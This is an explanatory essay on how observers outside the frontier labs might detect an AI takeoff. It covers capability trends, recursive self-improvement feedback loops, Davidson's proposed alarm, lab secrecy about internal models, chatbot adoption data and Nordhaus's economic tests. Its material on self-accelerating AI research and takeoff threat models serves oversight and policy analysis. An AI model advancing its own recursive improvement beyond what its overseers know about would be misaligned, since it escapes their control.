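# How to tell from outside the labs whether AI development is accelerating

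## What acceleration means and what an outsider can see

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade, and a few companies now do most of the research that produces the best models. These frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, increasingly use their own models in that research. If the models speed up the work, the next models arrive sooner and may speed it up further. People usually call a period in which AI progress becomes much faster than before, typically for this reason, a takeoff. Governments and the public have an interest in knowing whether a takeoff has begun, because faster progress leaves less time to find out what each new model can do and to guard against the dangers. But the labs hold most of the relevant records, and they may use their strongest models before anyone else sees them.

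### Level, speed and acceleration

Researchers often combine a model's results on many tests into one score, called a capability index. The level is the best score so far, and the speed is how many points the best score rises in a year. Acceleration is an increase in that speed. If the best score rises 15 points every year, progress may be very fast, but it is not accelerating. If the yearly gain then rises to 30 points and stays there, progress has accelerated to twice its earlier speed.

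A single jump can look the same for a while. Suppose the best score starts at 100 and something changes after the first year:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady speed of 15 points a year | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 |
| One jump of 15 extra points, then the old speed | 100 | 115 | 145 | 160 |
| Speed doubles to 30 points a year | 100 | 115 | 145 | 175 |

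After two years, the jump and the doubled speed have both brought the score to 145, so we can't distinguish them until the third year. One surprising model is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, however far above the old line it scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, addresses this by fitting several curves to the same scores, including a single straight line, a line that may break once, and curves that bend upward throughout. Another option fits a separate line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so that both the level and the slope can differ.

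This difficulty arose with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same speed. He writes that this argument fails once the scores of Anthropic's later, unreleased models are included.

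The scale of the index also matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope from Epoch AI's data in which each tenfold increase in training computation goes with a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A straight line on the ECI over time therefore already represents exponential growth in training computation, or improvements in methods that have the same effect. One person can call AI progress exponential while another, looking at the same line, denies that it is accelerating.

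### The research feedback loop

Labs improve AI mainly by using more computation to train models (training compute) or by improving their methods. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that yield the same capability from less computation, or more capability from the same amount.

The research feedback loop works by improving training methods. A lab's researchers use its latest model to write code, set up experiments and analyze results. With its help, they find improvements to the training process sooner. Those improvements let them train a more capable model with the same compute, and they use that model in the next round of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as delegating a growing share of its AI development to its models. It adds that no system can yet design and develop its own successor unaided, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

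Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the main delay in each turn of the loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. AI could also help design better chips or build more of them, but new designs take many months to reach the factories and new factories take years to build, so a sudden speed-up would most likely start in software.

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". It is now commonly called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but people use the term for different things. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, found that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to better AI, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for development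 without humans. For judging the pace of AI development, the useful quantity is the strength of the feedback.

Economists measure that strength with an equation that Charles Jones devised in 1995 for innovation in general. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed for a given capability halves. Ȧ is the improvement in A per unit of time, and L is research input, in the simplest case the number of researchers. The exponent λ sets how much additional research contributes, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

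Ȧ/A = L^λ / A^β

If β is above zero, every advance makes the next percentage gain harder. With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows. It holds steady only if research input keeps growing. Economists have observed this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and the frontier labs have fitted it too, with total staff growing two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

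With AI, research input now depends partly on A itself, because more efficient methods produce more capable models, which then contribute to research. Suppose A rises by 1%, with no new researchers or chips. If the resulting better models raise the output of research by more than β percent, the gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the growth rate rises. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their general condition is that a 1% rise in A must raise Ȧ by more than 1%, counting every route by which A affects Ȧ. If the total effect is exactly 1%, growth stays exponential, and if it is smaller, the growth rate falls toward zero.

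Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this condition with an example. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the next doubling takes only 3 papers, the two AI researchers finish it in 1.5 months, and later doublings come even faster as long as the number of papers required keeps growing that slowly. The tipping point between slowing and accelerating is when each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last.

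Nobody knows which side of the tipping point AI research is on. Forethought's researchers gave the software loop roughly even odds of accelerating by itself once AI has fully replaced human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues studied the present, when AI is mostly an assistant. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra ECI point made research at least 15% more productive, and that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived in early 2025. The 9% is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are probably too high, so the gap may be wider. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and the 15% threshold depends on a guess about how fast the labs' research input grows.

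Progress can also accelerate without meeting the condition. Labs may spend more money, or AI may take over part of the research and speed it up once, after which ideas get harder to find and the pace drops back.

### Uplift and progress speed-up

People use two different numbers to measure how much AI accelerates research. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise the output of a researcher or engineer. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, counts a person's total effective output and warns against inferring it from the volume of code. Coding is only part of the job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Progress speed-up is the factor by which the overall rate of AI progress rises, in one lab or in the whole field.

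Progress speed-up is normally the smaller of the two, because research needs computation as well as labor. A researcher with an AI assistant may write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day, but the experiment still has to wait for chips and then run on them. Experiments use much of a lab's computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

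How much this limits progress depends on whether labor can replace computation, for example if researchers choose better experiments or run them at a smaller scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive in their later paper. Even an accurate uplift figure is therefore compatible with a wide range of possible speed-ups.

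### Three questions and the rival explanations

An observer has to find out whether progress has sped up, whether AI is the cause, and whether the faster pace will continue. Each question needs different evidence. Scores tracked over a long enough period can show that progress has sped up, but they would look the same if something other than AI had caused it.

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for Mythos, which represented about six months of progress in two by Anthropic's own version of the index. The jump may have been luck, since a single model is weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic had also been behind on the public index, so it may have been catching up, which would make its own trend steeper without the frontier of the whole field moving any faster. Or it may have used an unusually large amount of training compute.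 Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was much larger, and a lab cannot repeat an increase of that size every few months. Todd found these explanations more plausible than a research feedback loop, because the uplift from earlier models seemed too small to have caused the jump.

New training methods are another possible explanation for faster progress. A method that human researchers discover can raise scores for a year or more, even if AI is not speeding up AI research. Reasoning models are the obvious example, which is why Epoch AI tries a separate trend line for them.

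Even someone who knew a lab's own rate of algorithmic progress might not be able to tell why it was rising. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* points out that labs have been adding chips for experiments at the same time as AI labor, and either could be responsible for faster progress. The essay suggests watching what happens when chip supply nears its limit. If progress keeps accelerating after that, labor, including AI labor, must account for a significant part of it. This is a good test in principle, but its result would come late.

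It is even harder to tell whether the pace will continue, because past speed is a poor guide. AI may be much better at some parts of the research than at others. For instance, if software already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that, and the gains then stop unless AI also speeds up other parts of the research. Data, chips or human judgment could also run short. METR found none of the evidence for such limits overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

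### What reaches outsiders

People outside the labs see the models that companies release, along with their prices and scores on public tests. They also see what the companies choose to report about their research, and some financial details in regulatory filings. Government statistics eventually show effects on the wider economy. Leaks fill a few gaps, though outsiders can rarely check them or know what the source left out.

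Most of the figures needed for the growth equation are missing. Cunningham and colleagues found little information on the training compute of models since 2024 and almost none on how much labs spend on running AI for their own research. Staff numbers are available, but they don't separate researchers from other employees. Outsiders also can't see unreleased models, so the gap between a lab's best internal model and its best released one can grow without any change in the public record. A lab that releases a backlog of models at once can then appear to have sped up when it has not.

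Even published reports can rest on evidence that readers never see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report, notes that the company relied heavily on internal research tests, internal monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey, but published only summaries of the results. In a November 2026 statement, which appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the labs. But he defended withholding what drives Anthropic's speed-up, saying that the information is commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

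The signals also differ in when they arrive. A leading indicator moves before a change has its main effects, and a lagging indicator moves afterwards. The share of a lab's computing that goes to AI research agents could be a leading indicator of takeoff, but early signals like this tend to be hidden from outsiders. Economic growth is a lagging indicator, because companies first have to release the models and customers have to find uses for them.

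### Davidson's warning sign

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) contains an early proposal for a concrete alarm. Under this proposal, a lab should treat it as a warning if it makes three years' worth of software progress, measured at the 2020 to 2023 pace, in only 18 months and AI is plausibly the reason. Software progress includes better algorithms, prompts, tools and fine-tuning. For a lab that used to halve its training requirements every year, three years of progress is an eightfold reduction, so achieving that in 18 months would be fast enough to trigger the alarm.

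Davidson chose the long window to avoid a false alarm from a lucky streak. He would accept a shorter one, a year of progress in six months, if AI is very likely the cause. He intends the doubled pace to come before the level he considers dangerous, when AI triples the speed of software progress. At that point the same lab would get its eightfold reduction in a single year. A lab that sees the warning sign should pause development unless it has strong protections, such as security against theft by a state and outside oversight of major decisions. If the cause is unclear, it should still pause long enough to investigate.

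Davidson acknowledges that the sign has a weakness, because there may be almost no time between double and triple speed if progress speeds up very suddenly. He therefore wanted labs to also test whether AI can do many research tasks by itself.

Only a lab can apply the rule as written. The rule calls for measuring software progress every two months, and outsiders cannot do this without knowing how much computation went into each model. Randomized trials and staff surveys would at least let outsiders check the judgment that AI is the cause. METR's estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled comes close to Davidson's threshold. But METR measured the growth of capabilities as a whole and compared it with 2024 and 2025, when progress may already have been faster than in Davidson's baseline years.

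## Chatbot use and the launch of GPT-5

Most people judge AI progress by the chatbots they use, which can mislead them. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Tests of longer and harder tasks showed no slowdown, but progress seemed to stall for chatbot users, and several prominent commentators concluded that AI had reached a plateau. Later models confirmed that progress had continued.

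### How people received GPT-5

Expectations for GPT-5 were very high. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that using it was like talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. The day after the launch, *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, reported that the model did about as well as OpenAI's existing products on several coding tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard, GPT-5 scored well below a competitor, Grok 4. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, thought this was the plateau and a sign that progress through sheer scale was ending.

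The launch went badly too. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, now had a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower, more capable one, and the router failed for part of the first day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman admitted that the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that within days more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. Newport likened the new model to a routine iPhone upgrade.

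In *GPT-5*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus conceded that the model was not terrible and might be a moderate improvement. But he pointed out that it still broke the rules of chess and misread images, as earlier models had. He attributed these failures to a weakness he has criticized for decades, that such systems generalize poorly beyond the kinds of examples in their training data. He concluded that scaling alone would not produce AI with the general abilities of a person.

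David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, drew a different conclusion two days after the launch. In a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints, he acknowledged strong improvement in quality and price but rejected the prediction of a rapid takeoff in which one model improves itself and leaves the others far behind. He wrote that the leading models had similar scores and that companies kept overtaking one another, which should be impossible in such a takeoff. He also allowed that this could change, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) noted.

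Sacks's evidence shows how close the companies are to one another, which is little help in judging how fast they are advancing. If every frontier lab sped up by the same factor, they would still overtake one another, but more often. His comparison also covered only released models.

### What the tests found, then and later

METR had measured GPT-5's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the result as about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which Transformer reported as a record for a language model. This result doesn't mean that GPT-5 could reliably do two hours of work. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

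Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". A week later, Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* said it fit the existing exponential curve perfectly. Either way, the result was evidence against a plateau but only weak evidence of acceleration.

GPT-5 was on the trend line but looked like a disappointment, partly because of its name. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, explained that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used roughly 100 times as much computation in the main phase of training as the model before. GPT-5 had no such increase, but many people expected another jump of that size because of the number 5.

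Another reason was that releases had become more frequent. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), citing METR, says the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. OpenAI had released its previous leading model, o3, in April 2025, four months before GPT-5. At the rate METR found, task length grows by about 50% in four months, a much smaller step than people remembered from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even if the underlying speed is the same.

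In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours and 42 minutes and again called the result on-trend, though the plausible range ran from 1 hour and 15 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) found that growth over the whole of 2025 had matched the historical rate. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If time horizons had doubled every seven months after GPT-5, they would have reached between five and six hours by then. The warning suggests that the newest models had neared or passed the limit of the test, so the people who saw a plateau in August 2025 were wrong about the next nine months.

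### How mass use can hide progress

In *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, written soon after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely had already argued that AI progress was becoming harder for the public to see. The best score on a test of fixing real software problems had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year, and models had overtaken experts on graduate-level science questions, but hardly anyone asks a chatbot to do either. Lovely also claimed that AI was already speeding up science, based partly on a study of materials researchers that MIT later said should be withdrawn.

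The full argument needs several premises. Chatbots already handled most everyday requests well, so there was little room for visible improvement. Most people don't use the strongest model or its most thorough setting. The number of users depends heavily on price, distribution and habit. And the labs may have stronger systems they have not released.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 98% of requests are everyday ones, such as rewriting an email, and 2% are tasks that would take a person a whole day:

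| Invented example | Share of requests | Success with old model | Success with new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 98% | 95% | 96% |
| Day-long tasks | 2% | 10% | 60% |
| All requests | 100% | 93.3% | 95.3% |

The new model can do six times as many day-long tasks, but overall success rises by only two percentage points. For someone who never tries a day-long task, success rises from 95% to 96%, which is too small a change to notice.

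The result depends on counting every request equally. If an everyday request replaces five minutes of human work and a day-long task replaces eight hours, the long tasks make up about two-thirds of the work requested. Measured by time, the share of work the model completes rises from 39% to 72%.

People also change what they ask for when a model improves, and this can lower average satisfaction. If the new model's success encourages them to make day-long tasks 20% of their requests, overall success falls to 88.8%, below where it started, even though the model has become better at both kinds of work.

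### What people ask chatbots to do

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on everyday requests. It used automated tools to classify a representative sample of conversations. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of use. Programming, where measured progress was fastest, accounted for only 4.2% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which draws on the same research.

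Whether chatbots already did these things well is less certain. The researchers also had software judge from users' follow-up messages whether an exchange had gone well. By mid-2025 good exchanges were more than four times as common as bad ones, according to a summary in eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). That is roughly 80% of the exchanges judged good or bad, well short of the 95% in the example, though the ratio had been improving. Ordinary users could therefore still notice better models, and apparently some did. Technical help, a small part of the traffic, had some of the most room for improvement, with a ratio of only about two to one.

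The data also leave out much of the use that would show the difference, because they cover only consumer accounts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), which updated the figures in May, still excluded business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, so people give their longest tasks to the excluded products.

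### Which models people use

There is stronger evidence that most people don't use the best available model. OpenAI had offered reasoning models for almost a year before GPT-5, but only 7% of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan and fewer than 1% of free users used one on a given day. The router quickly raised those shares to 24% of Plus subscribers and 7% of free users, by Altman's account in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

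Four months later, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, and gave them a fast model by default. According to a source familiar with the decision, daily use had fallen because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat. Cost probably also played a part, since reasoning uses more computation. Sending people to a more capable model had apparently made them use the chatbot less, so usage can fall even as capability rises.

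OpenAI continued to offer different models on different plans in 2026. When GPT-6 came to ordinary chats in October, free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest subscription, got the Luna version, while subscribers to more expensive plans got Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. In chat, only the Pro reasoning option used Astra, the version that also powered OpenAI's new always-on agents, which were at first limited to its top plans. Most users pay nothing. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reported just over 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in 18.

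Access is only part of the explanation. OpenAI found that among Plus subscribers, who all have the same models, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of words that a model generates while working through a problem. Even among people with company accounts who used ChatGPT every month, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis.

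These comparisons probably understate the gap, because they exclude the top consumer plan and Codex. Companies also tend to publish test results from settings that few people choose. OpenAI ran its GPT-5 tests at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

### What moves the number of users

ChatGPT's user numbers are easy to find and have grown greatly. Çıtak (2025) gives the figures for 2025, and CTV News gives the one for February 2026. Palazzolo and Woo obtained the July number from information OpenAI had shared internally (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*). OpenAI gave the September number to developers, according to TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). The monthly gains below are rough because they are calculated from these rounded totals.

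| Date | Weekly users | Average gain per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | |
| Early October 2025 | 800 million | about 48 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | about 21 million |
| Late July 2026 | nearly 1 billion | about 20 million |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 100 million |

User growth did not track AI capabilities. It slowed by more than half in October 2025, but METR's measurements show no such slowdown in AI progress. User growth then became about five times faster in the summer of 2026, and the totals are not enough to tell whether better models were the cause.

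Several other factors affected ChatGPT's growth. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* attributes the slower growth in late 2025 to the backlash against GPT-5 and to competition, especially from Google's Gemini, which benefits from being built into Google's search engine. Price matters too, and OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that the ads it now sells in ChatGPT help pay for free access. Politics had some effect in early 2026, when some consumers boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*. The number of people using Codex was rising quickly at the same time.

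The school calendar affects the data. David Deming, a co-author of the usage study, writes on forklightning that tutoring and teaching make up about a tenth of messages and that this use rises and falls with the school year. Growth in user numbers must also slow once most potential users have adopted a product, however good it becomes. ChatGPT had reached around 10% of the world's adults by July 2025.

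Chatbot data cannot test the last premise, about unreleased models, because customers don't use those models. The slow spread of reasoning models among free users suggests that even after a release, most people can take a year or more to start using a better kind of model.

### The case for watching adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that the real effects of AI depend on adoption. They compare AI to electricity and other earlier technologies, which changed the economy over decades as people and organizations learned to use them. On this view, a higher test score changes little until someone builds a useful product and others reorganize their work around it.

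OpenAI has partly accepted this point. In a report on business customers, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the main constraint was now the readiness of organizations, no longer the performance of models. It calls the gap between what AI can do and what people typically do with it a "capability overhang". Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI would benefit most from heavier use, and that the company treats people who use more reasoning as if that made them more productive.

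Adoption may also be slow because the models are less useful than their scores suggest. In August 2025 METR found that AI agents often wrote code that passed automatic tests but was unusable as it stood because of problems with formatting, test coverage or general quality. METR also says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people, unstated context and goals that software cannot score. When METR's researchers judged the results as a whole, success rates dropped substantially. Users who get unusable code from an agent and go back to simple questions may be judging the product sensibly.

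This is a serious objection to reading a two-hour time horizon as two hours of useful labor, but it is less damaging to claims about speed. If real usefulness is always a quarter of the measured time horizon, both double equally fast. Claims about speed are in doubt only if that fraction keeps shrinking, for example because companies train their models mainly on tasks that software can score.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that broad adoption matters for jobs and economic growth, but a research feedback loop needs adoption only inside a few labs, whose staff know the models well and can start using them before release. OpenAI reports that its average employee uses 15 times as much reasoning in ChatGPT as the typical Plus subscriber, without counting Codex, the main tool of its engineers and researchers. AI could therefore change AI research while most offices still use it for simple tasks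 like editing emails. However, heavy use by employees doesn't show that research is going faster, and they don't pay for it themselves.

### More informative usage data

The amount of work people delegate to agents is a better signal than the number of people who open a chatbot. Codex had about 2 million weekly users when ChatGPT had more than 900 million, so even a fivefold increase in Codex users would barely have changed a combined count. But according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, Codex produced 64% of the tokens that business customers received from the two products in June 2026.

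Use was also spreading beyond programmers. Between February and the middle of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users in businesses grew fivefold among engineers, 41-fold in sales and 108-fold in legal departments. The largest multiples may reflect very small starting numbers, which OpenAI doesn't give.

In the same data, the tenth of business customers with the highest use generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical customers in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many by June. Use at typical firms had grown only modestly over the past year. An average across all customers would have obscured this widening gap. But OpenAI selects the top tenth again each month by the same measure it reports, so the increase need not come from the same firms steadily using more AI.

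Tokens are also a poor measure of value, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a short answer can be worth more than a long one. An agent that keeps trying and failing generates many tokens. A change in price or usage limits can also raise the total. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI doubled the amount of agent work included in some subscriptions.

The length of unattended runs, or how long agents work before a person has to step in, would be more informative. This differs from METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an hour of unattended work may replace most of a person's day, but an agent may also spend that hour making no progress. The figure would therefore need to come with the share of results that people accept without redoing them and some record of how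 hard the tasks were.

Spending per heavy user would help show how much chatbot use is useful work. OpenAI added a $500-a-month plan in September 2026, 25 times the price of Plus. A company that keeps paying for agents after a trial period is better evidence of their value than a person who opens a free app once a week. Outsiders would need to know how much the heaviest users spend, whether they renew, and how much work they get for the money, since a price cut can reduce spending while use rises. These figures would still cover released products and arrive after any speed-up inside the labs.

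## Economic growth and productivity statistics

Most accounts of AI takeoff end in much faster economic growth, so the output and productivity statistics that governments produce every quarter are an obvious place to look for signs of a takeoff. The best-known attempt is by William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel Prize. His tests are useful for detecting a late stage of takeoff, but they would miss most of an early stage.

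### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether better computing could push economic growth above 20% a year, his working definition of a singularity. His answer depends on how readily people replace other things with information technology as it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If information becomes 1% cheaper relative to other goods, people buy σ percent more of it relative to those goods. The ratio of spending on information to spending on everything else then grows at this rate:

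(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the rates of productivity growth in the information sector and in the rest of the economy. If σ is above 1, spending shifts toward the fast-improving sector, which raises overall growth. If σ is below 1, the fast-improving sector's share of spending shrinks, and the slow sector eventually determines the rate of overall growth.

The same logic applies to production, where firms choose between labor and information capital such as computers and software. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and a σ of 1.25. Growth exploded, but only after about 70 years.

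He derived one test from consumer spending and six from production. The table's last column gives more recent evidence. Its ratings come from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, as of July 2026. The figures for pay and labor's share are official third-quarter data from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

| Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | 2026 |
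|---|---|---|
| Consumers shift spending to goods with fast-falling prices | No, a slight shift the other way | |
| Productivity growth rises | No, it averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | Yes, by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Strong evidence; labor's share is 53.0%, the lowest since 1947 |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | No, the yearly decline slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% | |
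| Capital grows much faster than output | No, slightly slower | |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Yes, but software, research and other intellectual property were still only 6.4% in 2012 | Mild to strong evidence |
| Wages grow faster and faster | No, growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Real hourly pay rose 1.0% in a year |

Even the two positive results implied that a growth takeoff was far off. In the simulation, growth took off once capital received about 80% of income, and Nordhaus expected the US to reach that level around 2100 if the trend since 2000 continued. Capital now receives 47% of income, counting everything that doesn't go to labor. If that share rises by half a percentage point a year, it would reach 80% in the 2090s, so a decade of rapid AI progress has hardly changed the projected date.

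The Stanford lab tracks 12 indicators, including some it added itself, such as electricity generation and interest rates. It rates six as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence, and sees no decisive sign of transformation. The strong ratings are weaker than they sound because the lab compares each indicator with a range centered on its 2010 level, so a trend that continues unchanged can eventually count as strong evidence. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, have been rising since long before ChatGPT.

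The lab also dropped one of Nordhaus's tests because the ratio of capital to output could move in either direction. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, but if machines become very productive, each unit of capital may yield more output and the ratio may fall.

More fundamentally, the tests aren't designed to find a research feedback loop. The economist Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the rate of innovation in Nordhaus's model never changes. Growth rises in the model because capital replaces labor throughout the economy. AI research could double in speed years before that happened.

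### Why a faster lab barely changes GDP

A sector's contribution to economic growth is its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth. If a sector makes up 1% of GDP, doubling its output raises GDP by 1%. If the doubling takes two years, it adds about half a percentage point to growth in each of those years, but nothing after that.

Research at the frontier labs is a small part of the economy. If it costs $50 billion a year, or about 0.15% of US GDP, doubling its output would add about 0.15% to GDP, once. The measured effect could be even smaller, because statisticians value most of the research a company does for itself at cost. If the same staff and chips produce twice as many discoveries, recorded output may not change.

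Ordinary revisions to growth estimates are about as large. Quartz (2026) reported that the government had cut its estimate of annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 2.0% to 1.6%. This revision lowers estimated output for the quarter by about 0.1%.

Productivity figures also arrive late and undergo large revisions. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put annualized growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. That estimate appeared on March 5, more than two months after the quarter ended. Less than three weeks later the estimate was 1.8%, according to Trading Economics' *US Labor Costs Fall Unexpectedly in Q3*. Growth in the second quarter of 2026 was revised up from 1.4% to 2.1%. Annualized growth in the third quarter was 3.6%, but productivity was only 2.1% higher than a year before.

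It takes several years of productivity data to establish a lasting change. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* uses a statistical model of shifts between periods of high and low growth, but even with years of data, the model gives only a probability that the economy is in a high-growth period. It can't identify the cause either. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues explain that the national accounts don't list AI separately but combine it with software, computing equipment and data.

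### Hidden investment and free services

Some economists think AI's benefits are already larger than the statistics show. One reason is the productivity J-curve, an idea that Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford lab's director, developed with two colleagues. A company that adopts a major technology has to retrain its staff and reorganize their work. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units, and the company moves 10 of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The new procedures are a valuable asset, but statisticians mostly don't count them as output. If the 100 employees later produce 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, and part of that rise is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

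Brynjolfsson argued in early 2026 that the US was moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase". He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The Decoder objected in *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* that spending on AI infrastructure may explain much of the output growth he cited, and noted that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also came to see signs of AI in the aggregate data after a large upward revision in March. But The Economist had estimated 2025 growth at 1.9%, just below the long-run average, in an article carried by The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

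The more optimistic figure may also partly reflect people and machines working harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* uses total factor productivity, the output growth that remains after accounting for labor and capital, and adjusts it for how intensively businesses use both. By that measure, productivity grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

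Timing is another problem for the harvest story. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), attributes most of the pickup to factors that predate generative AI.

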